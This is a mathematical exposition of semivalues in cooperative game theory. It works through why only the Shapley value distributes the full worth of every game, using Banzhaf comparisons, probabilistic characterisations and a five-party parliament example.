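A single game puts only one condition on the weights. Consider the weighted majority game [3; 2, 1, 1], in which player 1 needs either of the others to win and the others cannot win without player 1. No single player wins, two of the three pairs do, and so does the grand coalition. The average worth rises by 0, 2/3 and 1/3, and the total payout is

3 × [(2/3)q(1) + (1/3)q(2)] = 2q(1) + q(2).

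Because the size weights add up to 1, this equals 1 + q(1) − q(0). Every scheme with q(0) = q(1) therefore distributes exactly 1, however much weight it puts on joining both others. Here are three such schemes.

| Size weights | Player 1 | Players 2 and 3, each | Total payout here | Total payout if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
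| (0, 0, 1), marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The schemes divide the same total very differently, and changing the voting rule shows that two of them are inefficient. Banzhaf, with size weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), already fails to distribute exactly the full value in the original game, where its values sum to 5/4.

The same thing happens in the parliament. A rule with all its weight on joining exactly one other party gives party 1 a score of 1/2, parties 2 and 3 a score of 1/4 each, and parties 4 and 5 nothing, which adds up to 1. But if five equal members decide by simple majority, the same rule gives everyone 0, because two members are not a majority.

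An inefficient rule can still distribute the full value in a large class of games. The Banzhaf value does so in every game whose dividends all belong to single players and pairs, however many players there are, because its factor t × g(t) is 1 for both sizes. Suppose ten consultants earn a fee for each pair of them who work together, and larger teams earn nothing beyond the fees of the pairs inside them. Banzhaf splits each fee equally within the pair, as Shapley does, so the payments add up to the total fees. The two rules diverge once three consultants can produce something together that their pairs cannot.

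### Balance at every coalition

The efficiency condition can also be stated for individual coalitions, which gives the Shapley weights directly. If a coalition S has s members and is neither empty nor the grand coalition, its worth v(S) is added in the contribution of each member, who could join the rest of S, and subtracted in the contribution of each of the n − s outsiders, who could join S. The coefficient of v(S) in the total payout is therefore s × p(s−1) − (n−s) × p(s). The grand coalition has no outsiders, so its coefficient is n × p(n−1).

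Now change v(S) and leave all other worths alone. The full value v(N) stays the same, so the total payout of an efficient rule must too. The coefficient of v(S) must then be 0, and that of v(N) must be 1:

s × p(s−1) = (n−s) × p(s) for s from 1 to n−1, and n × p(n−1) = 1.

Carreras and Giménez use the same conditions. The solution starts from p(n−1) = 1/n and works down. With five players, p(4) is 1/5. Then 4p(3) = p(4) gives p(3) = 1/20, 3p(2) = 2p(3) gives p(2) = 1/30, 2p(1) = 3p(2) gives p(1) = 1/20, and p(0) = 4p(1) gives p(0) = 1/5. In general, going from p(n−1) down to p(s) multiplies 1/n by

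[1 × 2 × ... × (n−1−s)] / [(n−1) × (n−2) × ... × (s+1)],

and the result is

p(s) = s!(n−s−1)!/n!.

This equals 1/(n × C(n−1,s)), the Shapley weight.

These conditions also explain why the Banzhaf payouts do not generally sum to v(N). The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2^(n−1), so the coefficient of v(S) in the total payout is (2s−n)/2^(n−1), which is 0 only when S contains half the players. With five players, the coefficients for sizes 1 to 5 are −3/16, −1/16, 1/16, 3/16 and 5/16. Raising the worth of a coalition of three or four players therefore raises the total payout, and raising the worth of a smaller one lowers it, even though v(N) has not changed.

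For simple games, the same coefficients follow from Napel's remark that a player's number of swings equals the number of winning coalitions that contain the player minus the number that do not. In the sum over all players, each winning coalition therefore adds 1 for every member and subtracts 1 for every outsider. In the parliament, the two winning pairs contribute −1 each, the eight winning coalitions of three +1 each, the five coalitions of four +3 each and the grand coalition +5. The total is 26 swings, and 26/16 = 13/8.

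In a five-player game, the worth of a four-player coalition is added in the contribution of each of its four members, any of whom could have joined last, and subtracted in the contribution of the one outsider, who could join next. These terms cancel only if the outsider's contribution has four times the weight of each member's. The Shapley weights are therefore 1/5 for joining four others and 1/20 for joining three.

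*Efficiency Axioms for simplicial complexes* (2020) generalises this balance to rules that may weight each player's contributions differently and to settings where some coalitions cannot form. For every coalition that can still grow, the weights on its members joining last must have the same total as the weights on outsiders joining it. The weights behave like water flowing from the empty coalition to the grand coalition, with none gained or lost on the way. For a semivalue, the flow from coalitions of size s to those of size s + 1 is n × q(s). This amount must be the same for every s, so all the size weights must be equal.

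### One ordering at a time

Drawing a coalition size and then a coalition of that size, as in *Probabilistic values for simplicial complexes* (2020), gives the right Shapley weights for each player separately, but it does not show why the players' scores should add up to a particular total. Using a single random event that involves all the players helps to show this.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, uses the random orders of arrival that produce the Shapley weights. In any one order, the first player contributes v(first player) − 0, the second contributes v(first two) − v(first player), and so on until all players have arrived. The intermediate terms cancel, as they did for the averages earlier, so the contributions add up to v(N). If firm A arrives first, it contributes 10 and firm B contributes 40. If firm B arrives first, firm A contributes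 30 and firm B contributes 20. The contributions total 50 in both orders, so their averages, 20 for A and 30 for B, also total 50.

In a voting game, every order of arrival has exactly one pivot, the player who turns the coalition from losing to winning. The five parties can arrive in 120 orders. Party 1 is the pivot in 48 of them, parties 2 and 3 in 28 each, and parties 4 and 5 in 8 each.

One of Shapley's economic examples has a landlord who owns a cornfield but does not work it and peasants who work but own no land. A coalition of the landlord and k peasants earns f(k), and a coalition without the landlord earns nothing. Under the Shapley value, the landlord is equally likely to arrive in any position, so the landlord's value is the average of f(k) over every k from zero to the total number of peasants. Suppose there are four peasants and f(0) to f(4) are 0, 40, 70, 90 and 100. The landlord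 gets 300/5 = 60 and the peasants share the other 40 equally. Under the Banzhaf value, the landlord would get 65 and each peasant 12.5, a total of 115 from a crop worth 100.

Random orders are also useful for estimating Shapley values, because averaging each player's contributions over sampled orders gives estimates that add up to v(N) exactly, even with a single order. Sampling a separate coalition for each player generally gives estimates that add up to v(N) only approximately.

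Luce and Raiffa (1957) criticised the story of players joining one after another because, in a voting game, it seems to assume that everyone votes yes. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) shows that the assumption is unnecessary. In its model, a clerk calls the players in random order and each votes yes or no. The pivot is the voter whose vote settles the result, either by completing a winning coalition or by making defeat certain.

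The model extends to other games. A player who joins gets credit for the worth added to what earlier joiners could produce, and a player who refuses gets credit for the worth that the refusal rules out. If the players in S join and the rest refuse, the joiners' credits telescope to v(S) and the refusers' to v(N) − v(S). The total is v(N) in every roll call, whatever the probabilities of the votes, but the individual scores depend on those probabilities. If firm A always joins and firm B always refuses, A gets 10 and B gets 40 in either order.

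Kurz and Napel prove that the expected credits equal the Shapley value in every game exactly when the votes are exchangeable, meaning that all sets of yes-voters of the same size are equally likely. This holds, for example, if everyone always votes yes, or if each voter independently votes yes with the same probability. Exchangeable votes may also depend on one another.

Independent votes with even odds are therefore enough to produce the Shapley value, although they are also the usual basis for Banzhaf. Banzhaf counts the voters who could each reverse the result if everyone else's vote stayed fixed, and their number varies. In the parliament, if parties 1, 4 and 5 vote yes and parties 2 and 3 vote no, each of the three yes-voters could reverse the result. If only party 5 votes no, no single party could. The average number of such parties over all 32 combinations of votes is 13/8, the Banzhaf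 total. The Shapley value instead counts the vote that settles the result in a roll call, and there is always exactly one.

### What the proof needs

The threshold games force each size weight to be 1/n even if negative weights are allowed, and the weights then add up to 1 without a separate assumption. So dropping the monotonicity axiom from the definition of a semivalue would not admit any other efficient rule, as long as scores remain weighted sums of marginal contributions.

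The restriction to weighted sums of marginal contributions matters. The rule that splits any surplus or shortfall equally is also efficient, but it is not such a sum, because null players share in the split.

An efficient rule leads to the Shapley value only if it is also symmetric. For example, a rule that adds players in one fixed order and gives each player their marginal contribution is efficient but not symmetric. Robert Weber proved in 1988 that a rule in which each player has their own nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, is efficient exactly when it averages the players' contributions over some probability distribution on orders. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates this theorem in a survey of such rules.

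Without symmetry, checking the threshold games is not enough to show that a rule distributes the full value. Suppose that player A gets v(A), player B gets what B adds to player C, and player C gets what C adds to A and B. In each of the three threshold games, exactly one player gets 1, so the payoffs sum to the worth of the grand coalition. In the unanimity game on AB, all three get 0, although the grand coalition is worth 1. The rule fails because the three contributions do not come from a single order of joining. C's contribution assumes that C joins last, but B's assumes that C is already there when B joins.

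Threshold games are simple games, so the uniqueness result holds for power indices too. Weber states that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores add up to 1 in every simple game with a winning coalition, and credits the result to Dubey's 1975 paper. Einy and Haimanko cite Einy's 1987 paper for the same result.

The conclusion still holds if we exclude every voting rule that lets two separate coalitions pass contradictory proposals. Some threshold games allow this. For example, if any two of five members can pass a proposal, two separate pairs can pass contradictory ones. Unanimity games remain, because any two winning coalitions in the same unanimity game have members in common. Efficiency in those games requires t × g(t) = 1 for every size t, and the numbers g(1) to g(n) determine the whole semivalue.

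The weights can be unequal if a rule only has to be efficient for five-member bodies like the parliament, where exactly one of each coalition and its complement wins. Efficiency under simple majority among equals requires q(2) = 1/5. Efficiency for the parliament then requires q(1) + q(3) = 2/5, which leaves 2/5 for q(0) + q(4). The size weights (2/5, 2/5, 1/5, 0, 0) meet these conditions. Reversing the weights doesn't change any scores in bodies of this type, and the average of this list and its reverse is 1/5 at every size. Every member therefore gets exactly the Shapley score. If all five members must agree, however, these weights give everyone 0.

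## Weights that agree across player sets, and the probability behind them

So far the set of players has been fixed, and nothing in the definition of a semivalue links the weights for one number of players to the weights for another. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2026) gives the example of a rule that uses the Shapley weights when the number of players is odd and the Banzhaf weights when it is even. This rule is a semivalue on every fixed player set. Suppose the Catalan parliament admits a sixth party that holds no seats. The new party is a null player, and the other five can form the same majorities as before, but under this rule party 1's score would rise from 2/5 to 5/8 and the total payout from 1 to 13/8.

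### When a null player leaves

Let p_n(s) be the coalition weight p(s) in games of n players. Suppose player j is null, and let S be a coalition that contains neither i nor j. Player i adds the same amount to S as to S with j. In the n-player game these two contributions have weights p_n(s) and p_n(s+1). Once j has left, only the contribution to S remains, so player i's score stays the same in every game exactly when

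p_(n−1)(s) = p_n(s) + p_n(s+1) for s from 0 to n − 2.

Kępczyński and Skibski call a semivalue consistent if it meets this condition. The Shapley value is consistent because its six-player weights are 1/6, 1/30, 1/60, 1/60, 1/30 and 1/6, and adding each adjacent pair gives its five-player weights, 1/5, 1/20, 1/30, 1/20 and 1/5. The Banzhaf value is also consistent, since its six-player weights are all 1/32 and its five-player weights are all 1/16.

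Weights for a large player set therefore determine the weights for every smaller one, but some weights for a small set have no larger scheme behind them. Take three players and put all the weight on joining exactly one other, so that p_3 is (0, 1/2, 0). A four-player scheme behind it would need

p_4(0) + p_4(1) = 0, p_4(1) + p_4(2) = 1/2 and p_4(2) + p_4(3) = 0.

No weight can be negative, so the outer equations make all four weights 0, which contradicts the middle equation. The weights can be read as probabilities of the coalitions that player A might find on arrival. With two other players, the coalition always contains exactly one of them. With three others, B, C and D, it would have to contain exactly one player from every pair, which is impossible because at least two of the three are always both in or both out.

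The same contradiction arises whenever all the weight is on a single size strictly between 0 and n − 1. It does not arise for the dictatorial index, which puts all its weight on size 0, or for the marginal index, which puts all its weight on size n − 1.

Some other schemes can be extended, but only up to a limited number of players. The arithmetic weights (5, 4, 3, 2, 1)/48 from the parliament example extend to the six-player scheme (5, 5, 3, 3, 1, 1)/96. The theorem below quickly shows why they cannot be extended indefinitely.

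### One distribution for every number of players

Dubey and colleagues start from an infinite supply of players. Each game involves finitely many of them and the rest are null, so a rule that scores all these games has to be consistent. They prove that every such semivalue corresponds to exactly one probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with

p_n(s) = average of x^s (1−x)^(n−1−s),

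where x is a random number with that distribution. For a fixed x, this is the probability that a particular set of s players joins and the other n − 1 − s stay out, if each joins independently with probability x. Every consistent semivalue is therefore an average of binomial semivalues.

It is easy to check that any distribution gives a consistent semivalue. The weights are nonnegative, and for each x the probabilities of all the coalitions add up to 1. The consistency condition holds because

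x^s (1−x)^(n−1−s) + x^(s+1) (1−x)^(n−2−s) = x^s (1−x)^(n−2−s) × [(1−x) + x],

and the last bracket is 1. The harder part is to show that there are no other consistent semivalues. Dubey and colleagues give two proofs.

### A proof from moments

The moments of a distribution are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. Let a_k be the weight on joining all k others in a game of k + 1 players, so that a_0 = 1. The consistency condition, written as

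p_n(s) = p_(n−1)(s) − p_n(s+1),

yields every other weight by subtraction. For three players,

p_3(2) = a_2, p_3(1) = a_1 − a_2 and p_3(0) = 1 − 2a_1 + a_2.

For larger player sets, the weights are differences of differences, and so on. The sequence a_0, a_1, a_2, ... therefore determines the whole semivalue, and it can be any sequence that starts at 1 and for which all these repeated differences are nonnegative.

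The moment problem is the classical question of which sequences are the moments of some distribution. Felix Hausdorff showed that, for distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, these are exactly the sequences just described, and that each comes from only one distribution. So exactly one distribution has a_k as its average of x^k for every k. Subtraction then gives the formula for all the other weights.

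These moments are the unanimity-game scores from earlier. In the unanimity game on t players, a member adds value only when the other t − 1 are already present, so the member's score g(t) is a_(t−1), the average of x^(t−1).

### A proof from exchangeable events

The other proof treats joining a coalition as a random event. For any finite group drawn from the infinitely many players other than i, the weights give the probability of each pattern of joining and staying out. The consistency condition ensures that ignoring one member of the group leaves the same probabilities that the weights give for the smaller group. Kolmogorov's extension theorem then combines these distributions into a single random process, in which each of the infinitely many players either joins or stays out.

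By symmetry, the probability of a pattern depends only on how many players join. Events with this property are called exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of exchangeable events behaves as if a number x were first drawn at random and each event then happened independently with probability x. The distribution of x is unique, and it is the one in the theorem.

De Finetti's theorem needs the infinite sequence. In the three-player scheme where exactly one of the two others joins, joining is exchangeable, but if one joins, the other does not. A shared x cannot produce this, because one player's joining is evidence that x is high and so never lowers the chance that another joins.

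The arithmetic weights fail for the same reason. Adding neighbours twice reduces (5, 4, 3, 2, 1)/48 to the three-player weights (16, 12, 8)/48. With two other players, the probability that both join is 8/48 = 1/6, and the probability that a particular one joins is (12 + 8)/48 = 5/12. If these weights came from a distribution of x, the average of x would be 5/12 and the average of x² would be 1/6, or 24/144. But the average of x² cannot be less than the square of the average of x, which is 25/144. Any other nonzero step between the weights leads to the same contradiction, so the Banzhaf value is the only arithmetic semivalue for three or more players that belongs to a rule for unlimited player sets.

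### What the distribution means

The distribution describes uncertainty about how willing the other players are to join, assuming they are all equally willing. The Banzhaf value fixes x at 1/2, so one player's decision carries no information about another's. The Shapley value treats every x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A player then joins with probability 1/2 if nothing is known about the others, but 2/3 if one other player is known to have joined.

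| Distribution of x | Semivalue | Score of each member in a unanimity game on t players | Size weights for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Shapley | 1/t | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/5 |
| Always 1/2 | Banzhaf | 1/2^(t−1) | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 |
| Always α | Binomial | α^(t−1) | varies with α |
| Density 6x(1−x) | Beta, a = b = 2 | 6/[(t+1)(t+2)] | (5, 8, 9, 8, 5)/35 |
| Density 2x | Beta, a = 2, b = 1 | 2/(t+1) | (1, 2, 3, 4, 5)/15 |
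| 0 or 1, equally likely | Average of dictatorial and marginal | 1 if t = 1, otherwise 1/2 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1)/2 |

The beta distributions form a two-parameter family whose density, or relative likelihood at each x, is proportional to x^(a−1) (1−x)^(b−1). With a = b = 1 the density is flat, which gives the Shapley value. Raising a and b together concentrates x around 1/2 and moves the scores towards the Banzhaf value, while unequal parameters favour large or small coalitions. Researchers use this family to value training data. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside the binomial semivalues, but its formula reverses the signs of both exponents. The printed formula has an infinite total when either parameter is 2 or more, so it cannot be a probability distribution in those cases.

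The semivalue with density 2x can also be interpreted without joining probabilities. In *Power measures derived from the sequential query process*, Pritchard, Reyhani and Wilson (2012) draw the members of a voting body in random order until those drawn can win. A player's power depends on how much longer this takes, on average, if the player no longer counts towards winning. In the parliament, it takes 3 draws on average to reach a majority, and 4.2 if party 1's seats do not count. Multiplying the difference by 2/(n+1), which is 1/3 here, gives party 1 a score of 2/5.

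That is also party 1's Shapley score. The parliament is its own dual, so the score stays the same when the weights are reversed, which replaces the density 2x with 2(1−x). The average of the two densities is flat, and the flat density gives the Shapley value. But if all five parties have to agree, the density 2x gives each of them 1/3, compared with 1/5 under Shapley.

### Straffin's two kinds of voter

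In *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices* (1977), Philip Straffin derives the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices from assumptions about voters. He gives each voter a probability of voting yes and asks how likely a given voter is to have a swing. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, states the two assumptions as follows.

- Homogeneity: one number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is every voter's probability of voting yes.
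- Independence: each voter has a separate probability, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Homogeneity gives the Shapley–Shubik index and independence gives the Banzhaf index. Both assumptions use the uniform distribution, but it is the distribution in the theorem only under homogeneity. Under independence, each voter's probability averages 1/2 and is independent of the others', so the votes are equivalent to independent fair coin tosses.

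In the parliament, suppose that the other parties each vote yes with probability x, and write y for x(1−x). Party 1 has 2, 6 and 2 swings on joining one, two and three others, so its chance of a swing is

2x(1−x)³ + 6x²(1−x)² + 2x³(1−x) = 2y(1+y).

The chance of a swing is y(1+2y) for parties 2 and 3, and 2y² for parties 4 and 5. At x = 1/2, y is 1/4 and the chances are 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which are the Banzhaf scores. Over all x from 0 to 1, y averages 1/6 and y² averages 1/30, which gives the Shapley scores of 2/5, 7/30 and 1/15. Every party is most likely to have a swing when x is 1/2, so uncertainty about x lowers all the scores.

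Leech interprets homogeneity as a body whose members share a set of values, with all possible sets of values equally likely, so some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. Under independence, members have no such shared reaction. Leech also shows that the Banzhaf index follows from a much weaker assumption than Straffin's. The voters' probabilities can come from different distributions, as long as they are independent and each have mean 1/2. For example, some members may have made up their minds on nearly every issue while others waver.

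The same coin tosses give the Shapley value in Kurz and Napel's roll-call model, because only the vote that settles the outcome gets credit, rather than every vote that could reverse it.

Straffin also allowed mixtures of the two assumptions, in which members of a group share one probability and different groups have independent ones. Braham and Steffen (2002) point out in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* that a voter with more votes can then have less power than a voter with fewer. Napel's three-member council under simple majority is an example. Suppose the members with 37% and 15% share a probability and the member with 48% has an independent one. The 48% member has a swing when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 1/3. Each of the other two has a swing when their ally and the 48% member disagree, which happens with probability 1/2.

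Critics object that such a measure is no longer a priori, because it uses information about voters that the voting rule does not contain. Braham and Steffen reply that the standard indices also assume a grouping, since Shapley–Shubik puts all voters in one group and Banzhaf puts each voter in a separate one. That is fair, but only these two groupings treat all voters alike. Any other grouping requires deciding which voters resemble each other, and the resulting measure is generally not symmetric, and therefore not a semivalue.

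### Owen's extension and the full value

The common probability x also allows a proof by calculus that the Shapley value is efficient. In 1972 Guillermo Owen extended a game from definite coalitions to uncertain ones. Suppose each player i joins independently with probability x_i. The multilinear extension of the game is the expected worth of the resulting coalition,

f(x_1, ..., x_n) = sum over all S of v(S) × (product of x_i for i in S) × (product of 1−x_j for j outside S).

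If every x_i is 0 or 1, this is the worth of an ordinary coalition. For the two firms,

f = 10x_A(1−x_B) + 20x_B(1−x_A) + 50x_A x_B = 10x_A + 20x_B + 20x_A x_B.

The numbers on the right are the dividends, 10, 20 and 20. This is true in general, because the probability that all members of T join is the product of their x_i.

The function is linear in each variable, so its rate of change as x_i increases is the difference between its values at x_i = 1 and x_i = 0, which is player i's expected marginal contribution. For firm A it is 10 + 20x_B, which runs from 10 if B never joins to 30 if B always does. A consistent semivalue is this rate of change with all the probabilities set equal to x, averaged over the distribution of x.

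Now let h(x) be the value of f when every player joins with probability x. Since f is defined on a cube with a dimension for each player, h describes its values along the cube's main diagonal, from h(0) = 0 when nobody joins to h(1) = v(N) when everyone does. Raising x raises all the players' probabilities at once, so by the chain rule h'(x) is the sum of all their expected marginal contributions at x. Therefore

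total payout = average of h'(x) over the distribution of x.

If the distribution is uniform, this average is the integral of h' from 0 to 1. That integral is h(1) − h(0) = v(N) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the Shapley value is efficient.

For the two firms, h(x) = 30x + 20x² and h'(x) = 30 + 40x, which averages 50 when x is uniform. For the parliament, the dividends give

h(x) = 2x² + 2x³ − 5x⁴ + 2x⁵ and h'(x) = 4x + 6x² − 20x³ + 10x⁴.

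The slope is 0 at both ends and highest in the middle, where it is 13/8, the Banzhaf total. Its average over the interval is 1.

For any given game, some binomial semivalue distributes exactly the full value, because a continuous slope equals its average at some point. In the parliament, α is about 0.225 or 0.775, and for the two firms it is 1/2. No single α works for all games.

Unanimity games show that only the uniform distribution gives a semivalue that always distributes the full value. In a unanimity game that requires t players, an efficient semivalue gives each of them 1/t, so the average of x^(t−1) must be 1/t for every t. These are the moments of the uniform distribution, and no other distribution on [0, 1] has the same moments.

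This argument needs unanimity games of every size, while the counting proof works for each fixed n. With only n players, just the first n − 1 moments of the distribution of x affect the scores. If x is 1/2 − 1/√12 or 1/2 + 1/√12 (about 0.21 or 0.79), each with probability 1/2, its first three moments match those of the uniform distribution, so this distribution gives exactly the Shapley value for up to four players. When five players must all agree, it gives each of them 7/36 and leaves 1/36 undistributed. For any fixed number of players, some non-uniform distribution gives exactly the Shapley value. Leech's description of homogeneity, with its uniform distribution, as necessary for the Shapley–Shubik index is therefore true only if there is no upper limit on the size of the bodies the index has to cover.

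### Games with a continuum of players

Some games have so many small players that it is convenient to treat them as infinitely many. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives the example of a company with a few major stockholders and an "ocean" of minor ones. Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, studied British companies for which only the largest holdings were on record. One of two ways Leech handled the missing data was to assign all the other shares to infinitely many holders of negligible size.

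First suppose that everyone is negligible and that a coalition's worth depends only on its share of the total. For example, a coalition with a share m of the workforce produces F(m), with F(0) = 0. If each worker joins independently with probability x, then by the law of large numbers the share that joins is almost exactly x. A small group with share m then adds about m × F'(x). Its score is therefore m times the average of F'(x), and the total payout is that average. F replaces h here, and a uniform x again distributes the full value, F(1).

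If F(m) = √m, returns diminish and the whole workforce produces 1. A group with a tenth of the workers gets 0.1 when x is uniform. Using only the slope at x = 1/2 would give the group 0.071 and leave about 29% of the output undistributed.

Dubey and colleagues characterise the semivalues on a large space of games that have no individually significant players and are limits of polynomials in such shares. These semivalues again correspond to distributions of x, but only to those with a bounded density. The bound matters because, in the square-root game, the average of F'(x) is infinite if x has density 1/(2√x), which grows without limit near 0. With a bounded density, the total payout in a monotonic game is at most v(N) times the highest value of the density.

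This condition excludes the Banzhaf value, which puts all the probability on the single point 1/2. Suppose that the first half of the workforce produces nothing and that output then rises steadily from 0 to 1. The slope of F is 0 just below 1/2 and 2 just above it, so it is undefined at 1/2, the only point the Banzhaf value uses. A uniform average still gives a total of 1, because a single point doesn't affect it.

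Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, identifies this as one of two obstacles to extending the Banzhaf value to a continuum of players. The other is that the usual axioms for the value lose their meaning. One axiom requires that two players not lose by merging into one. In a continuum, merging two negligible players leaves the game unchanged, so the axiom imposes no restriction. Another axiom, due to Owen, concerns two-tier voting, in which groups elect delegates to a council. With a continuum of delegates voting at random, the coalition of yes-voters generally has no well-defined expected worth.

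Haimanko solves the first problem with a stricter notion of limit, under which games have a slope at every point. The Banzhaf value is then the slope at 1/2. The games may also include individually significant players, called atoms. An atom's Banzhaf value is its expected marginal contribution when exactly half of the continuum has joined and each of the other atoms joins with probability 1/2.

Every game with finitely many players belongs to this space, so the council in Owen's axiom can be finite even if the groups are not. The axiom requires a voter's score in the two-tier game to equal the voter's score within the group multiplied by the delegate's score in the council. It applies to groups in which one side wins whenever the other loses. With three groups of three voters and simple majority at both levels, Banzhaf gives each voter 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The multiplication works because when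 voters say yes with probability 1/2, so do their delegates. If the voters' probability were 1/4, the delegates' would be 10/64. The probabilities 0 and 1 also stay the same from voters to delegates, but they lead to the dictatorial and marginal indices, which can give every player 0. Haimanko proves that Banzhaf is the only semivalue on this space that satisfies the axiom and gives at least one player a nonzero score in every finite monotonic game with some positive worth.

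Voting games remain outside this space because worth jumps from 0 to 1 at the quota. Neyman (1982), in *Semi-Values of Political Economic Games*, studies games in which a coalition earns an amount that varies smoothly with its share, but only if that share reaches a quota α. Such games appear in models of taxation by majority. Each continuous semivalue on this space is determined by the density of x and a multiplier on the credit players receive for the jump at the quota. The multiplier can be chosen separately from the density because the jump occurs at a single point, and changing a density at one point changes no average. Suppose a coalition earns its share if that is at least 1/2, and nothing otherwise. With a uniform x and a multiplier c, the total payout is c/2 for the jump plus 1/2 for the growth after it. An efficient rule needs c = 1 as well as a uniform x.

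Efficiency no longer singles out one semivalue when atoms and a continuum appear in the same game. A relabelling can exchange two atoms or two negligible players, but not an atom and a negligible player, so symmetry does not require both kinds to have the same x. Haimanko shows that a semivalue may use one probability for the atoms and another for the continuum, with any joint distribution of the two. This joint distribution may also differ between the atoms' scores and the continuum's scores.

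Suppose a game has a landlord, who is an atom, and a continuum of peasants. A share r of the peasants produces r with the landlord and nothing without the landlord. If the landlord joins with probability z, the expected output is r × z. When r and z rise together from 0 to 1 and each side is credited with the growth it causes, the landlord gets 1/2 and the peasants together get the other 1/2. If r rises to 1 before z starts to rise, the landlord gets everything, and in the opposite order the peasants do. Any path from nobody to everybody distributes exactly 1, again by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Sergiu Hart found this family of efficient rules in 1973, and Haimanko later proved that every efficient semivalue on the space is an average of them.

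## How far the other semivalues miss the full value

In the Catalan parliament, the Banzhaf scores add up to 5/8 more than the full value. If all five parties had to agree, the scores would add up to 11/16 less. Both errors arise because a semivalue multiplies each coalition's dividend by a factor that depends only on the coalition's size.

### The payout in a unanimity game

In the unanimity game on a coalition T with t members, a member of T adds 1 when joining a coalition that contains the rest of T, and otherwise adds nothing. The member's score g(t) is therefore the total weight on coalitions that contain the other t − 1 members. Such a coalition may also include any j of the n − t players outside T, so

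g(t) = sum over j from 0 to n−t of C(n−t,j) × p_n(t−1+j).

*What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) derives this formula for all semivalues. For the Banzhaf value with five players and t = 3, it gives (1 + 2 + 1)/16 = 1/4.

By the consistency condition, g(t) equals p_t(t−1), the weight on joining all the others in a game of t players. The t members together therefore receive

t × p_t(t−1).

This is the multiple for size t. An efficient rule would pay exactly 1.

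| Semivalue | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Binomial, α = 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.92 | 2.048 | 2.048 |
| Marginal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

For a binomial semivalue the multiple is t × α^(t−1). As t grows, more members receive a share, but each is less likely to find all the others present. With α = 0.8, the multiple rises until t = 4, is the same at t = 5, and then falls. This semivalue therefore distributes more than the full value in unanimity games with 2 to 12 members, and less in larger ones.

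### The power game

Carreras and Giménez, following Irinel Dragan, apply a semivalue to the whole game and to the smaller game played by each coalition alone. The resulting power game assigns each coalition S the total payout its members would receive if they were the only players. In Napel's three-member council under simple majority, for example, the Banzhaf power game assigns 1 to each pair and 3/2 to the full council.

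The power game of the unanimity game on T is the same game multiplied by t × p_t(t−1). If S lacks a member of T, no player in S can add anything, so the total payoff in S is 0. If S contains T, the players in S outside T are null, and the members of T together receive t × p_t(t−1).

Payouts are linear, so each coalition's dividend in the power game is its original dividend times the multiple for its size. The parliament's Banzhaf total of 13/8 is therefore the sum of 2 from pairs, 1.5 from coalitions of three, −2.5 from coalitions of four and 0.625 from the coalition of all five parties.

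The next table gives the Banzhaf power game for all the winning coalitions. Losing coalitions are worth 0 in both games.

| Coalitions | Worth in the parliament | Worth in the power game | Sum of members' Banzhaf scores in the full parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 145, 234, 235 | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| 124, 125, 134, 135 | 1 | 1 | 9/8 |
| 123 | 1 | 5/4 | 11/8 |
| 2345 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
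| 1245, 1345 | 1 | 5/4 | 5/4 |
| 1234, 1235 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 12345 | 1 | 13/8 | 13/8 |

No Banzhaf multiple is above 1, so the Banzhaf value never distributes more than the full worth of a game without negative dividends, such as a unanimity game. The parliament has negative dividends because its winning coalitions overlap. Its five minimal winning coalitions have a dividend of 1 each, but all the dividends must sum to the grand coalition's worth, which is 1. The remaining dividends therefore sum to −4, with −6 from the larger coalitions short of the grand coalition and 2 from the grand coalition itself.

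The Banzhaf value distributes 4.25 of the 5 but subtracts only 3.25 of the 6. A party receives its part of a pair's dividend if its partner joins, which has probability 1/2, but bears its part of a four-party correction only if all three other parties join, which has probability 1/8. The last dividend adds 0.625, for a total of 1.625.

The power game also shows whether any group would be better off on its own. Dragan, in *On the Inverse Problem and the Coalitional Rationality for Binomial Semivalues*, calls a semivalue coalitionally rational in a game if every coalition receives at least as much in the full game as the semivalue would give it if everyone else left. The Banzhaf value is coalitionally rational in the parliament, since no entry in the last column is below the one beside it. The Shapley value is not, because parties 1 and 2 together receive 19/30 in the full parliament but would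 share 1 if they were the only parties.

Other semivalues can fail too. For the three-member council, Dragan uses the coalition weights 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which give each member 1/2. Two members then receive 1 in total, but would receive 5/4 under the same semivalue if the third left.

### Large voting bodies

If all n members of a body must agree, the Banzhaf total is n/2^(n−1), which quickly approaches zero as n grows. Under simple majority, the total grows without limit. If n is odd, with n = 2k + 1, a member has a swing when the other 2k members split evenly, which has probability C(2k,k)/2^(2k) under random voting. Napel uses Stirling's formula for factorials to show that this probability falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the body's size. The probability is about 1/√(πk), and multiplying it by n gives a total of about √(2n/π).

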